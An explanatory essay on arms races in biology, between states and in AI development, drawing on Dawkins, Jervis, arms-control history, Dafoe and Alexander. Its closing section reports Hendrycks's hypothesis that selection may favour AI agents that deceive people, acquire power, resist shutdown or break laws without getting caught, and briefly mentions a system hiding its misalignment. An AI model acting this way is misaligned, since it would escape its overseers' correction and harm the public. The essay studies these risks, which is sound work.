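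*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested three models in dilemmas about public goods, shared resources and collective risk, and found that larger populations did worse. Simulated users copied whichever agents earned the most. In large groups, selfish agents came to dominate all three games, and everyone ended up with low payoffs. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation over public goods and shared resources, but not in the collective-risk game.

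## Arms races in nature

Unlike the players in those experiments, animals, plants and bacteria can't read the rules or try to predict what their rivals will do. They still escalate against each other, because variants that outcompete their rivals leave more offspring. Microbiologists can restart some of these contests from frozen samples to test whether the outcome is the same.

### Escalation and unequal stakes

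The standard account comes from the biologists Dawkins and Krebs in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). If foxes become faster, more of the slow rabbits die, so rabbits become faster too, which favours still faster foxes. When each adaptation provokes a counter-adaptation, the result can be runaway escalation.

Dawkins and Krebs did not think most evolution works this way. Species that compete for the same thing tend to diverge, for instance by eating different foods, instead of escalating. Races between equals are more likely within a species, as when males fight over females, and Dawkins and Krebs suggested that such races may even drive lineages to extinction. A trait can spread because its carriers outbreed their neighbours, even as it makes the whole species more likely to die out.

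Predators and prey have unequal stakes in an arms race, because a rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one misses a meal. Dawkins and Krebs used this "life-dinner principle" to argue that selection should be stronger on the prey, which should therefore tend to stay ahead.

The principle had received little formal testing until McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, worked out when it holds. In their model, each predator makes a attacks per unit of time, of which a share p succeed. Poor hunting raises a predator's death rate by b/(ap), so b measures how easily predators starve. Selection is stronger on the prey only if:

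b < (ap)² × (predators/prey) × (predators' death rate from other causes/prey's death rate from other causes)

Suppose a is 1, half of all attacks succeed, b is 0.1 and the two death rates from other causes are equal. The right-hand side is 0.25 when there are equal numbers of predators and prey, so selection is stronger on the prey. It falls to 0.025 when there are ten prey for every predator, and selection is then stronger on the predators. Selection is equally strong on both at 2.5 prey per predator, and in nature prey usually outnumber predators by more than that. Each rabbit then meets a fox so rarely that other dangers matter more to its survival. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life-dinner principle holds only if all else is equal, which is rarely the case.

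Dawkins and Krebs listed several possible outcomes of an arms race. One lineage may drive the other to extinction, or reach its own optimum and so keep the other from reaching one. Both may settle at a point where no small change would benefit either, as flowers and bees may have done. The race may also cycle indefinitely. It is therefore hard to predict how a race will turn out just from seeing two lineages escalate.

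### How rising costs stop a race

Forest trees show why escalation usually stops short of ruin. In *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), Dawkins imagines a "Forest of Friendship" in which every tree is ten feet tall. The trees get as much light as they would in a tall forest and waste hardly any wood on trunks. But a mutant that grows to eleven feet shades its neighbours and gains more from the extra light than it loses by growing the extra foot. Its descendants take over until every tree is eleven feet tall, and then a twelve-foot tree has the advantage.

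Trees stop growing taller when another foot of height would take more from them than it adds. Suppose a tree's normal share of light is worth 200 units and standing a foot above its neighbours adds 6. Each foot of trunk subtracts a tenth of its height above the ground in feet, so the tenth foot subtracts 1 unit and the sixtieth subtracts 6.

| Height of every tree | Cost of one more foot | Gain from growing it alone | Value left to each tree |
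|---|---|---|---|
| 10 feet | 1.1 | 6 | 194.5 |
| 30 feet | 3.1 | 6 | 153.5 |
| 60 feet | 6.1 | 6 | 17 |

The trees stop growing at 60 feet, by which point competing for height has used up most of the benefit they get from the light. Below that height, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

If wood took twice as much to grow, the race would stop at 30 feet and each tree would keep 107 instead of 17. Making escalation more demanding for everyone can therefore leave everyone better off. This works because each tree bears the burden of growing its own trunk. It would work much less well in a race where most of the harm from going further fell on others, as it might if an AI developer lost control of its system.

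The stopping point also moves when conditions change. Long, thin legs make a gazelle fast, but they break easily and use up food that could have gone into offspring. As Dawkins explains, gazelles with few predators do best with shorter legs, so an arms race can reverse.

### Bacteria and the viruses that kill them

Biologists have watched the drawbacks of escalation slow an arms race in the laboratory. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it can evolve together for about 450 bacterial generations. Koskella and Brockhurst (2014), in *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, describe two phases. In the first, which lasts 200 to 250 generations, the bacteria repeatedly evolve resistance and the viruses repeatedly overcome it, so the bacteria come to resist more kinds of virus than their ancestors did, and the viruses come to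 infect more kinds of bacteria.

Then the escalation slows. Bacteria often become resistant by altering molecules on their surface, which then do their normal job less well, and viruses that can infect many kinds of bacteria seem to grow more slowly. The populations stop evolving ever broader attack and defence and enter fluctuating selection, in which viruses adapt to the most common bacteria, rare bacteria gain an advantage and become common, and the viruses adapt to those. *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) tracked this change in both the organisms' abilities and a virus gene. It suggests that many arms races may end this way, since broad defences have drawbacks in many other species too.

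By contrast, in early experiments with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the race usually ended after about one round, when the bacteria evolved a resistance that the virus could not overcome. Many mutations can make a bacterium resistant by removing the molecule to which the virus attaches, but a virus needs particular mutations to attach to something new. Koskella and Brockhurst suspect that long cultivation in the laboratory had also left these strains with less scope to evolve.

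Even the same two organisms can switch between escalation and fluctuation, depending on how often they meet. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, grew bacteria and viruses together in soil. Selection fluctuated in undisturbed soil, but mixing the soil started an arms race. Mixing brings bacteria into contact with more viruses, so the benefits of broad resistance outweigh its disadvantages.

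### Toxic newts and resistant snakes

Newts of the genus *Taricha*, which live along the Pacific coast of North America, have a nerve poison called tetrodotoxin in their skin. Some carry enough to kill 10 to 20 people. The common garter snake can eat them because many of its populations have evolved resistance. *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* (Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie, 2008) compared the two species at 28 localities from British Columbia to southern California.

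Researchers estimated how fast an average local snake could crawl after eating a local newt. If the snake kept more than 85% of its normal speed whichever newt it ate, differences in toxicity hardly mattered to either species, so neither put pressure on the other to evolve. If every newt slowed the snake to below 15% of its normal speed, the snakes could eat none of them. Between those limits, the arms race could continue.

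| Localities | Newts | Snakes | Likely history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Little or no toxin | About as resistant as their ancestors | The race never started |
| 18 | From slightly to extremely toxic | Roughly matched to the newts | The race may be continuing |
| 4 | Moderately to highly toxic | The most resistant known | The snakes escaped the race |

No newt population was too toxic for the local snakes. The life-dinner principle predicts the opposite, but it may not apply here because a snake that attacks a deadly newt also risks its life. Genetics may also have helped the snakes. In one of the four populations that escaped, the snakes' extreme resistance comes from a change to a single amino acid (a building block of proteins), so it could have spread quickly.

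These histories are inferred from observations at a single point in time. The six localities that show no sign of an arms race might once have had one that later reversed because the traits it produced reduced fitness, although Hanifin and colleagues found no localities that seemed to be partway through such a reversal.

Matching weapons do not prove that an arms race produced them. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, studied 169 snakes and 138 newts at nine places in Washington and Oregon. The snakes' resistance followed local toxin levels more closely than their ancestry could explain, which is good evidence that they had adapted to the newts. But a newt population's genetic relationship to other newt populations predicted its toxicity better than local conditions or the snakes' resistance did. The snakes seem to have adapted to toxin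 levels that owe a good deal to where the newts' ancestors lived.

### Gould, Conway Morris and the tape of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked in *Wonderful Life* (1989) what would happen if one could rewind the history of life by half a billion years and let it run again. The seas then held animals with many strange body plans, few of which survived. Gould thought the survivors may simply have been lucky. He expected any replay to follow a path "radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology*).

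Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same fossils. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* (2026) summarises his view that Earth offers a limited number of ways to live, each with a limited number of workable designs, so evolution keeps arriving at the same ones. His main evidence is convergence, in which lineages independently evolve the same solution. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), he gives the example of the rotating motor that drives a microbe's tail. This motor evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, a different group of single-celled organisms.

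Convergence shows that an outcome can recur, but a list of convergent cases leaves out the lineages that faced the same problem and never solved it. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, therefore put more weight on experiments that replay evolution many times. They found that outcomes often repeat when defined broadly, for instance as changes to the same gene, and less often when defined as exactly the same mutation.

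### Twelve populations and one surprise

The best-known replay began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded twelve identical populations of *E. coli*. Each lives in a flask with a little glucose for food and about twelve times as much citrate, which the species normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After 60,000 generations, the populations had a lot in common. According to *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (2026), their fitness rose along similar curves, with gains shrinking over time, and mutations accumulated in many of the same genes. Half of the populations evolved unusually high mutation rates, and separate lineages came to coexist in three quarters of the twelve.

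Only one *E. coli* population evolved the ability to live on citrate, and it took about 31,500 generations. By then, each population had gone through billions of mutations, according to the research abstract in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*. The decisive mutation copied a stretch of DNA and placed a gene for importing citrate beside a switch that is active when oxygen is present. Further mutations made citrate use efficient, and by 33,000 generations the citrate users dominated their flask.

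To test whether citrate use was a rare accident that could have happened in any population at any time, Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from frozen samples of the population that had evolved it. Citrate use rarely evolved again, and never in bacteria from before generation 20,000. Bacteria from the branch that had originally produced it were more likely than others to evolve it again, so earlier mutations had evidently improved the odds.

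Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted the decisive change into bacteria from different stages of the experiment. It raised fitness by about 1% in the original ancestor, although the evidence for any benefit was fairly weak, and by 2.4% in the bacteria that were about to evolve citrate use. But it harmed 11 of 23 other strains, cutting fitness by more than 20% in five of those.

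The bacteria could probably have evolved to use citrate from the start, but bacteria with much better mutations for living on glucose would have displaced any early citrate users. Some of the mutations that spread during this competition then made citrate use harmful. Citrate use became likely only after other mutations had removed that harm and competition had slowed enough for a slight advantage to survive. Leon and colleagues conclude that intense competition can hide a valuable innovation for many generations.

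The long wait also depended on the experiment's conditions. Taylor reports in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* that other scientists got citrate users sooner when they changed some of those conditions.

### When history matters

How mutations interact largely determines whether an outcome depends on history. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that if each mutation had the same effect whatever came before it, later changes would not depend on earlier ones. But when a mutation helps only bacteria that already carry another, the order in which the mutations arise matters.

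An outcome that depends on history can still be predictable. Under certain laboratory conditions, *E. coli* and a virus called lambda go through what *More evolvable bacteriophages better suppress their host* (2024) calls a "predictable arms race". The bacteria shut off the virus's usual point of entry, and the virus evolves to use another. *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* (2022) found that selection favours this switch only if the virus has already acquired certain mutations and the bacteria have become resistant. The race is predictable because each stage tends to produce the conditions for the next.

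Existing genetic variation can also make evolution more repeatable. In the *Beyond Fixation* (2026) experiment, populations with different founders reached very similar genetic states under the same selection. Selection acted on variants already present, so the populations did not depend on a rare new mutation as Lenski's bacteria did.

Fitness rose in all twelve of Lenski's populations, but citrate use appeared in only one. Selection favoured both changes where they occurred, so nobody who had seen only the population that evolved citrate use could have told which change was common to all twelve. People who say that competition favours reckless AI developers face the same difficulty, because they have only one race to observe. Biology also gives more support to broad predictions than to narrow ones, and the prediction that companies will compete for a valuable technology by skipping safety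 work is much narrower than the prediction that they will compete for it.

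## Arms races between states

Governments, unlike bacteria, can see where an arms race is heading and negotiate to stop it. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist, developed the first mathematical theory of arms races to explain how the European powers had armed themselves before the First World War. His theory left out foresight and negotiation and treated the powers' behaviour as almost mechanical.

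### Richardson's equations

Let x and y be the levels of arms in two countries. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give Richardson's equations as:

- dx/dt = ky − ax + g
- dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reaction terms, k and l, measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The fatigue terms, a and b, measure how much the expense of a country's own arms discourages it from building more. The hostility terms, g and h, represent a country's tendency to arm even against an unarmed rival, and negative values represent goodwill.

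The first country stops changing its arms when x = (ky + g)/a, so each extra unit on the other side eventually leads it to add k/a units. The second country adds l/b units for each unit the first one adds. Once both have reacted, one extra unit has therefore come back as kl/(ab) units. If this is less than 1, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the race settles down. The condition for stability is:

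ab > kl

Suppose a and b are 0.2 a year and g and h are 1. If k and l are 0.1, both countries settle at 10 units. If they start at 30, they fall to about 17 after ten years and 13 after twenty. If k and l are 0.3, arms levels grow without limit, and two countries that start at 10 reach 44 after ten years and 138 after twenty.

Strong reactions do not always produce a race. If k and l are still 0.3 but both countries feel goodwill, with g and h at −1, the outcome depends on whether they start above or below 10 units, a tipping point like the tipping share in a stag hunt. From 12 units each, they reach 25 each after twenty years. From 8 each, they disarm completely in about sixteen years.

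Slow reactions can also destabilise a race that would otherwise settle. Faria and Martynyuk add a delay for intelligence gathering, political debate and building factories, and find that the longest safe delay is a third of what an earlier paper had calculated. In the stable example, this limit is 5.2 years. With a longer delay, a small difference between the two countries grows into wider and wider swings. They conclude that peace is impossible past this threshold. That goes too far, because the equations describe levels of arms and don't include a decision to go to war.

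Richardson thought people were guided by "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical". The states in his model have no aims and never consider what a rival wants, hide weapons or propose treaties. The model also takes k, the strength of a state's reaction to its rival's arms, as given, so it cannot explain why some weapons alarm a neighbour and others don't.

### When arming for safety alarms a rival

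The political scientist Robert Jervis offered an explanation in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He defined the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could threaten any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies.

How bad the dilemma is depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of attacking forces, a state can answer a rival's extra dollar with 50 cents, and the rival needs even less to answer that. The race fades, as in Richardson's stable case. If it takes $1.50 of defence to offset a dollar, each response is larger than the one before. When attack has the advantage, both sides also have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

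It matters just as much whether others can tell defence from attack. A fort cannot invade anyone. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder for an army to cross the border in either direction. When weapons differ in this way, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming others, and an aggressor gives warning by what it buys. Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds:

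| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons for attack and defence look alike | Peaceful states behave like aggressors, and races and pre-emptive wars are likely | Arming still alarms rivals, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| Weapons for attack and defence look different | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still pay | States have little reason to race |

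He thinks Europe before 1914 came close to the top left and most of history to the top right.

The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought it hopeless to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, since a weapon is either "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis concedes that almost any weapon can help an attacker, but argues that some help much more than others. Heavy mobile guns, for example, matter most to an army that has to break through fortifications. A harder problem is that governments misjudge whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. In 1914 most expected a quick victory for whoever attacked first, but trenches and machine guns stopped the attackers.

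States may not always be worse off when attack becomes easier. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) presents a model in which states do best when defence is so easy that deterring an attack requires few arms. As attack becomes easier, their welfare falls and then rises again, so they do worst somewhere in the middle.

### Showing restraint and checking it

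Promises do little to reassure a rival, because an aggressor would make the same ones. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a gesture is convincing if a state that planned to exploit its rival would lose too much by making it. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. An army preparing to invade the West would have needed those tanks far more than one with no such plan. Suppose a Western government had thought there was a 50% chance that Moscow was peaceful, and that a peaceful leadership would make such a cut 80% of the time and an aggressive one 20%. After the cut, it should have raised its estimate that Moscow was peaceful to 80%.

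*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) argues that gestures meant to show peaceful motives are often dangerous or unconvincing. When defence has the advantage, every state buys defensive weapons, so buying them doesn't show that a state is peaceful, and only a large concession would. Montgomery concludes that a state can safely reveal peaceful motives only if attack and defence look different and neither has the advantage.

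Inspections could replace trust, but states seldom accept them because, as Katzke and Futerman noted, inspectors may also see other military secrets. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) models why some weapons are easier to limit than others. Suppose that avoiding a race is worth 10 to the two sides together, and that a side that tries to arm secretly loses 1 by trying and gains 50 if it succeeds. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, a deal can hold as long as the rival has about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the rival needs an 87% chance of detection. At 30%, even certain detection isn't enough, because the cheat may have its weapons before the rival can respond.

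### Battleships

From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet, hoping to force Britain to treat it with more respect. Britain, which depended on imported food, built more ships in reply. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would allow Britain to conquer Germany. Jervis calls this half right, because the German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but the British navy already threatened German trade and colonies.

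Britain and Germany could see each other's battleships under construction and read each other's naval budgets. Even so, in 1909 the British government feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its programme, and ordered eight battleships in one year instead of the four it had first planned. Germany turned out to be building more slowly than Britain had feared.

Naval talks between Britain and Germany failed in 1912 because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. But Germany was already shifting money to its army by then, and Britain kept its naval lead. Fatigue, in Richardson's sense, had slowed the race more than diplomacy had. The rivalry had pushed Britain towards France and Russia, but when war came in 1914, the pressure to strike first came from the armies. Jervis notes that the navies prepared to defend themselves, because submarines, mines and coastal guns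 made attacking a fleet in harbour hopeless.

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for another battleship race. In Washington in 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit their battle fleets instead. Japan accepted a fleet three fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. These terms left the Japanese fleet too weak to win far from home and the American fleet without secure bases from which to attack Japan.

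The treaty needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build in open shipyards. Coe and Vaynman found that the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. The powers never agreed on limits for armies and aircraft, because France insisted on inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weak, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own weaknesses.

The naval limits held for about fourteen years, though competition moved to cruisers, which had no limit on numbers until 1930. Japan was expanding in China and resented its smaller share. It could leave without cheating, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The other powers could see a rival's shipyards, which gave them time to respond but did not make Japan content with the existing order.

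### Missiles and germs

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other might destroy its missiles on the ground. An early American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed. By 1972 both governments could use satellites to count missile silos, and they agreed to limit missile launchers, without inspections, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to this improved ability to observe the other country's weapons from outside its territory.

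The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of the same year restricted defences against missiles. Jervis explains that defences, usually reassuring, become threatening with nuclear weapons, because a state that could protect its cities could attack without fearing retaliation. Missiles on submarines are comparatively reassuring, because they can survive an attack and are poorly suited to destroying the other side's submarines. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that the ABM Treaty lasted partly because people who wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage for their own side could all support it without agreeing on its purpose.

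SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so the race largely shifted to warheads as both sides fitted several to each missile. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty made deeper cuts. It banned a whole class of land-based missiles, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under inspection. An earlier round of talks had failed, and Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal became possible once the two sides saw less danger in letting inspectors in. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

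The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. Weapons work can take place in small laboratories that look much like vaccine laboratories, so satellites were of little use for detecting it. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

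This is a clear case of successful cheating, since the Soviet Union carried on for almost two decades after the United States had stopped. But the weapons never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, so the United States survived being deceived.

### Races against imagined rivals

Secrecy can also make a rival look stronger than it is. In 1955, American observers at a Soviet air show overestimated the number of heavy bombers, apparently because the same aircraft flew past more than once. The resulting fear of a "bomber gap" helped justify building more American bombers. Spy plane flights soon showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer bombers than forecast.

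The "missile gap" followed. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet rockets, and in the late 1950s American forecasters predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. In September 1961, US intelligence estimated from satellite photographs that it had between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, yet it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Correcting the mistake removed one argument for the build-up, but by then the programme had other supporters.

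Something similar happened with the first atomic bomb. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. But the German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time for the war, and only a modest research effort continued. Allied investigators found papers showing this in Strasbourg in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned when he learned that the Germans had given up, but nearly everyone else stayed. The project continued with new aims, including the defeat of Japan.

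Mistaken beliefs can also prevent a deal. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear the inspectors, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

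Officials sometimes fail to consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did. Given only those three possibilities, building looked like the obvious choice. A government that reasons this way can bring about the race it expects.

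### How often arms races end in war

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace reported that serious disputes between major powers nearly always led to war if both sides had been arming quickly, and hardly ever did otherwise. Paul Diehl could not reproduce this in 1983. Miller (2025) sets their counts beside a later one by Susan Sample and a new one of his own:

| Study | Disputes after an arms race | Share that became wars | Other disputes | Share that became wars |
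|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 28 | 82% | 71 | 4% |
| Diehl (1983) | 13 | 23% | 73 | 12% |
| Sample (1997) | 53 | 26% | 204 | 8% |
| Miller (2025) | 95 | 21% | 2,229 | 8% |

Wallace's figure is much too high. He measured an arms race by multiplying the two sides' rates of growth in military spending, but he never published the data, and his method may have counted cases in which only one side was arming. He also split each world war into many separate pairs of countries, so most of his evidence came from two wars. The difference Diehl found is small enough to be due to chance.

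The later studies do find a link between arms races and the escalation of disputes. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Sample found it using several measures of arms races and sets of disputes, and she still found it after removing the contested pairs from the world wars. In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), she found it in disputes between two major powers or two minor ones, but not in disputes between a major and a minor power. Miller counts a build-up only if both rivals were already arming before the confrontation, and a war only if at least 1,000 people died. He is still revising his measure of build-ups.

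These percentages measure how often disputes ended in war, not how often arms races did, and one long rivalry can produce many disputes. An arms race that deterred both sides from starting a dispute would not be counted, which could make arms races look more dangerous than they are. Governments also arm when they already expect to fight, so the same quarrel may cause both the race and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for research to establish whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Even setting these problems aside, about four in five confrontations after a build-up in Miller's data stopped short of war.

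### Where the pessimists are right

Some critics think that arms control fails because the parties want different things. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, so they have no interest in the stability the United States hopes to negotiate. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) describes a century in which American idealism about agreements repeatedly put the United States at a disadvantage. Japan's departure from the naval treaties fits this view. British policy in the 1930s does too, because leaders had learned from 1914 not to provoke an insecure neighbour and applied that lesson to Hitler.

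Governments have also done badly at restraining weapons they expect to be decisive. When American officials debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could safely wait even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters, who won the debate, said that if the Russians had it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that his government would have taken an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness. An American plan in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control had already failed, and SALT I came only after each side had enough missiles to destroy the other. The superpowers limited weapons they already had, which is much easier than agreeing not to build a decisive one.

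Violations of arms control agreements are weaker evidence for pessimism than they appear. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences acknowledges that Russia has broken several agreements, but argues that American monitoring and timely responses helped stop it from gaining a clear military advantage. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

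New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving both countries without such limits for the first time in decades (Sobhan, 2026, *New START*). Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply before the deadline (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). On the day the treaty expired, he called for a better one, but no negotiations were under way (Arms Control Association, 2026, *The End of New START and What's Next?*). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and warned that they would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

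## Selection among societies and among AI systems

People who think the race is inevitable can argue that even if most governments and companies agreed to hold back and kept their word, whoever refused would grow faster and eventually dominate. This is probably their best argument. It doesn't require anyone to be greedy, frightened or badly informed, and one persistent holdout may be enough.

### When competition overrides choice

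The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, developed a general version of the argument in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change largely regardless of what people want. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he responded to critics of that view who used to say that a technology merely opens a door: "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

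He describes several layers of selection. A community can try almost any way of living on a small scale, but to last and spread it needs resources, so it must compete successfully in the economy and eventually deal with armed neighbours. If a new technology gives one group an advantage, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. This can happen with little conquest, because governments foresee the danger and adapt in advance, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of repeatedly crashing aircraft.

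Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who came to power at the start of the seventeenth century, largely closed the country to foreigners. Dafoe says they also brought its gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns until the skill died out. That is exaggerated, since Japanese lords kept matchlock guns throughout the period, but Japan did fall far behind Europe in weapons. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. Within fifteen years the old regime had fallen, and its successor began to learn Western industry and warfare.

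The same case shows how much choice a society can have. Japan's policy lasted more than 200 years because the sea protected it and no foreign power was both able and willing to end it. Competition removed Japan's choice only when a rival had built up an overwhelming advantage and could use it at Japan's coast.

Dafoe also thinks the answer depends on the scale of analysis. Scholars who follow the design of a single machine see people arguing and choosing, while those who look across centuries see societies converging on whatever works, and he thinks both can be right. His determinism therefore gives weaker support than it first appears to the claim that an AI race is inevitable. Even if powerful AI will arrive this century whatever anyone does, people may still be able to delay it by ten years, and ten years of safety research could matter a great deal. The delay would fail if someone who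 refused to join it could turn a short lead into lasting supremacy.

Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments. He points out that the market rewards some kinds of safety, because an AI assistant that does not do what its users want is a poor product. He suggests that without researchers who worried about AGI, companies might have developed today's methods for training well-behaved assistants perhaps two years later. He is less confident that the market would prepare developers for a system that hides its misalignment, because the problem might appear only when it was already dangerous.

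### Moloch

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) makes a bleaker version of the argument in *Meditations on Moloch*. Moloch, a god to whom parents sacrificed their children, is his name for competition that destroys what the competitors themselves value. People compete for something, such as profit, and one of them gets a little more of it by giving up another good, such as leisure or safety. The others do the same or go out of business. In the end nobody is ahead, everybody has lost the good, and the competitors look for the next thing to give up.

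In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi quotes an example of Alexander's in which coffee growers discover a pesticide that raises their yields but makes their customers sick. If neither the customers nor the government knows about it, growers who use the pesticide can undercut those who don't.

Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not already destroyed everything people value: there are spare resources, competitors face physical limits on what they can sacrifice, companies have to please their customers, and people can coordinate. He expects technology to weaken all but the last. For instance, employers have a reason to let workers rest because exhausted workers produce less, but replacing the workers with machines would remove that reason. A strict government might suppress competition at home, but he thinks it would lose to less restrained societies abroad. He hopes for a "Gardener",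 a superintelligence that would protect human values from competition. So he doesn't treat the outcome as predetermined either, though his remedy requires somebody to build a superintelligence safely while the race continues.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness can prevail if people are, say, 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. Even that much concern for others can change what people choose. Suppose a pesticide earns a grower 100 and costs each of 10,000 customers 1. A grower who gives their losses 5% of the weight of his own counts them as 500 and doesn't use the pesticide. But a completely selfish neighbour would still use it, and could drive him out of business. A little kindness is therefore not enough if selection removes the people who have it.

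How much that matters depends on how fast selection works. Suppose that countries with 90% of the world's economy restrain AI and grow by 2% a year, while the rest race ahead. If the racing countries grow by 4% a year, they need about 113 years to match the total output of the restrained countries. At 10% they need 29 years, and at 30% only nine. Ordinary differences in growth therefore leave plenty of time to negotiate or change course. The argument from selection becomes urgent only if AI makes its users grow at unprecedented rates, or gives them a military advantage before an economic one.

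The restrained countries could also exclude the holdouts from their trade, investment and technology. If this cut the holdouts' growth from 10% to 1%, selection would favor the restrained countries instead. The coalition would have to act while it was still much larger than the holdouts, and each member would be tempted to leave the expense of enforcement to the others. Alexander's worry about less restrained societies abroad applies to a single country or a small alliance, but much less to a coalition that includes every country able to compete.

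People can also change what competition rewards. If a law required laboratories to test coffee for the pesticide, growers who used it would lose their buyers, and competition would drive them out of business. This works only for harms that a test can find in time.

### Natural selection without nature

Selection could act on AI systems as well as on the societies that build them. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection can occur without genes, as long as there is variation, retention (later versions resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some versions spread more than others). He expects AI to meet all three conditions because companies adapt AI agents to many different tasks, build new models from old ones, and copy the designs that succeed.

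Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some illegal ones, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. In a similar way, agents that deceive people, acquire power or resist being switched off might become common although no engineer set out to build them. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that they act in ways that help them survive and spread, with little regard for humans, whether or not they feel anything. Biological selection often takes thousands of years, but he thinks AI systems that design their successors could fit many generations into a few minutes.

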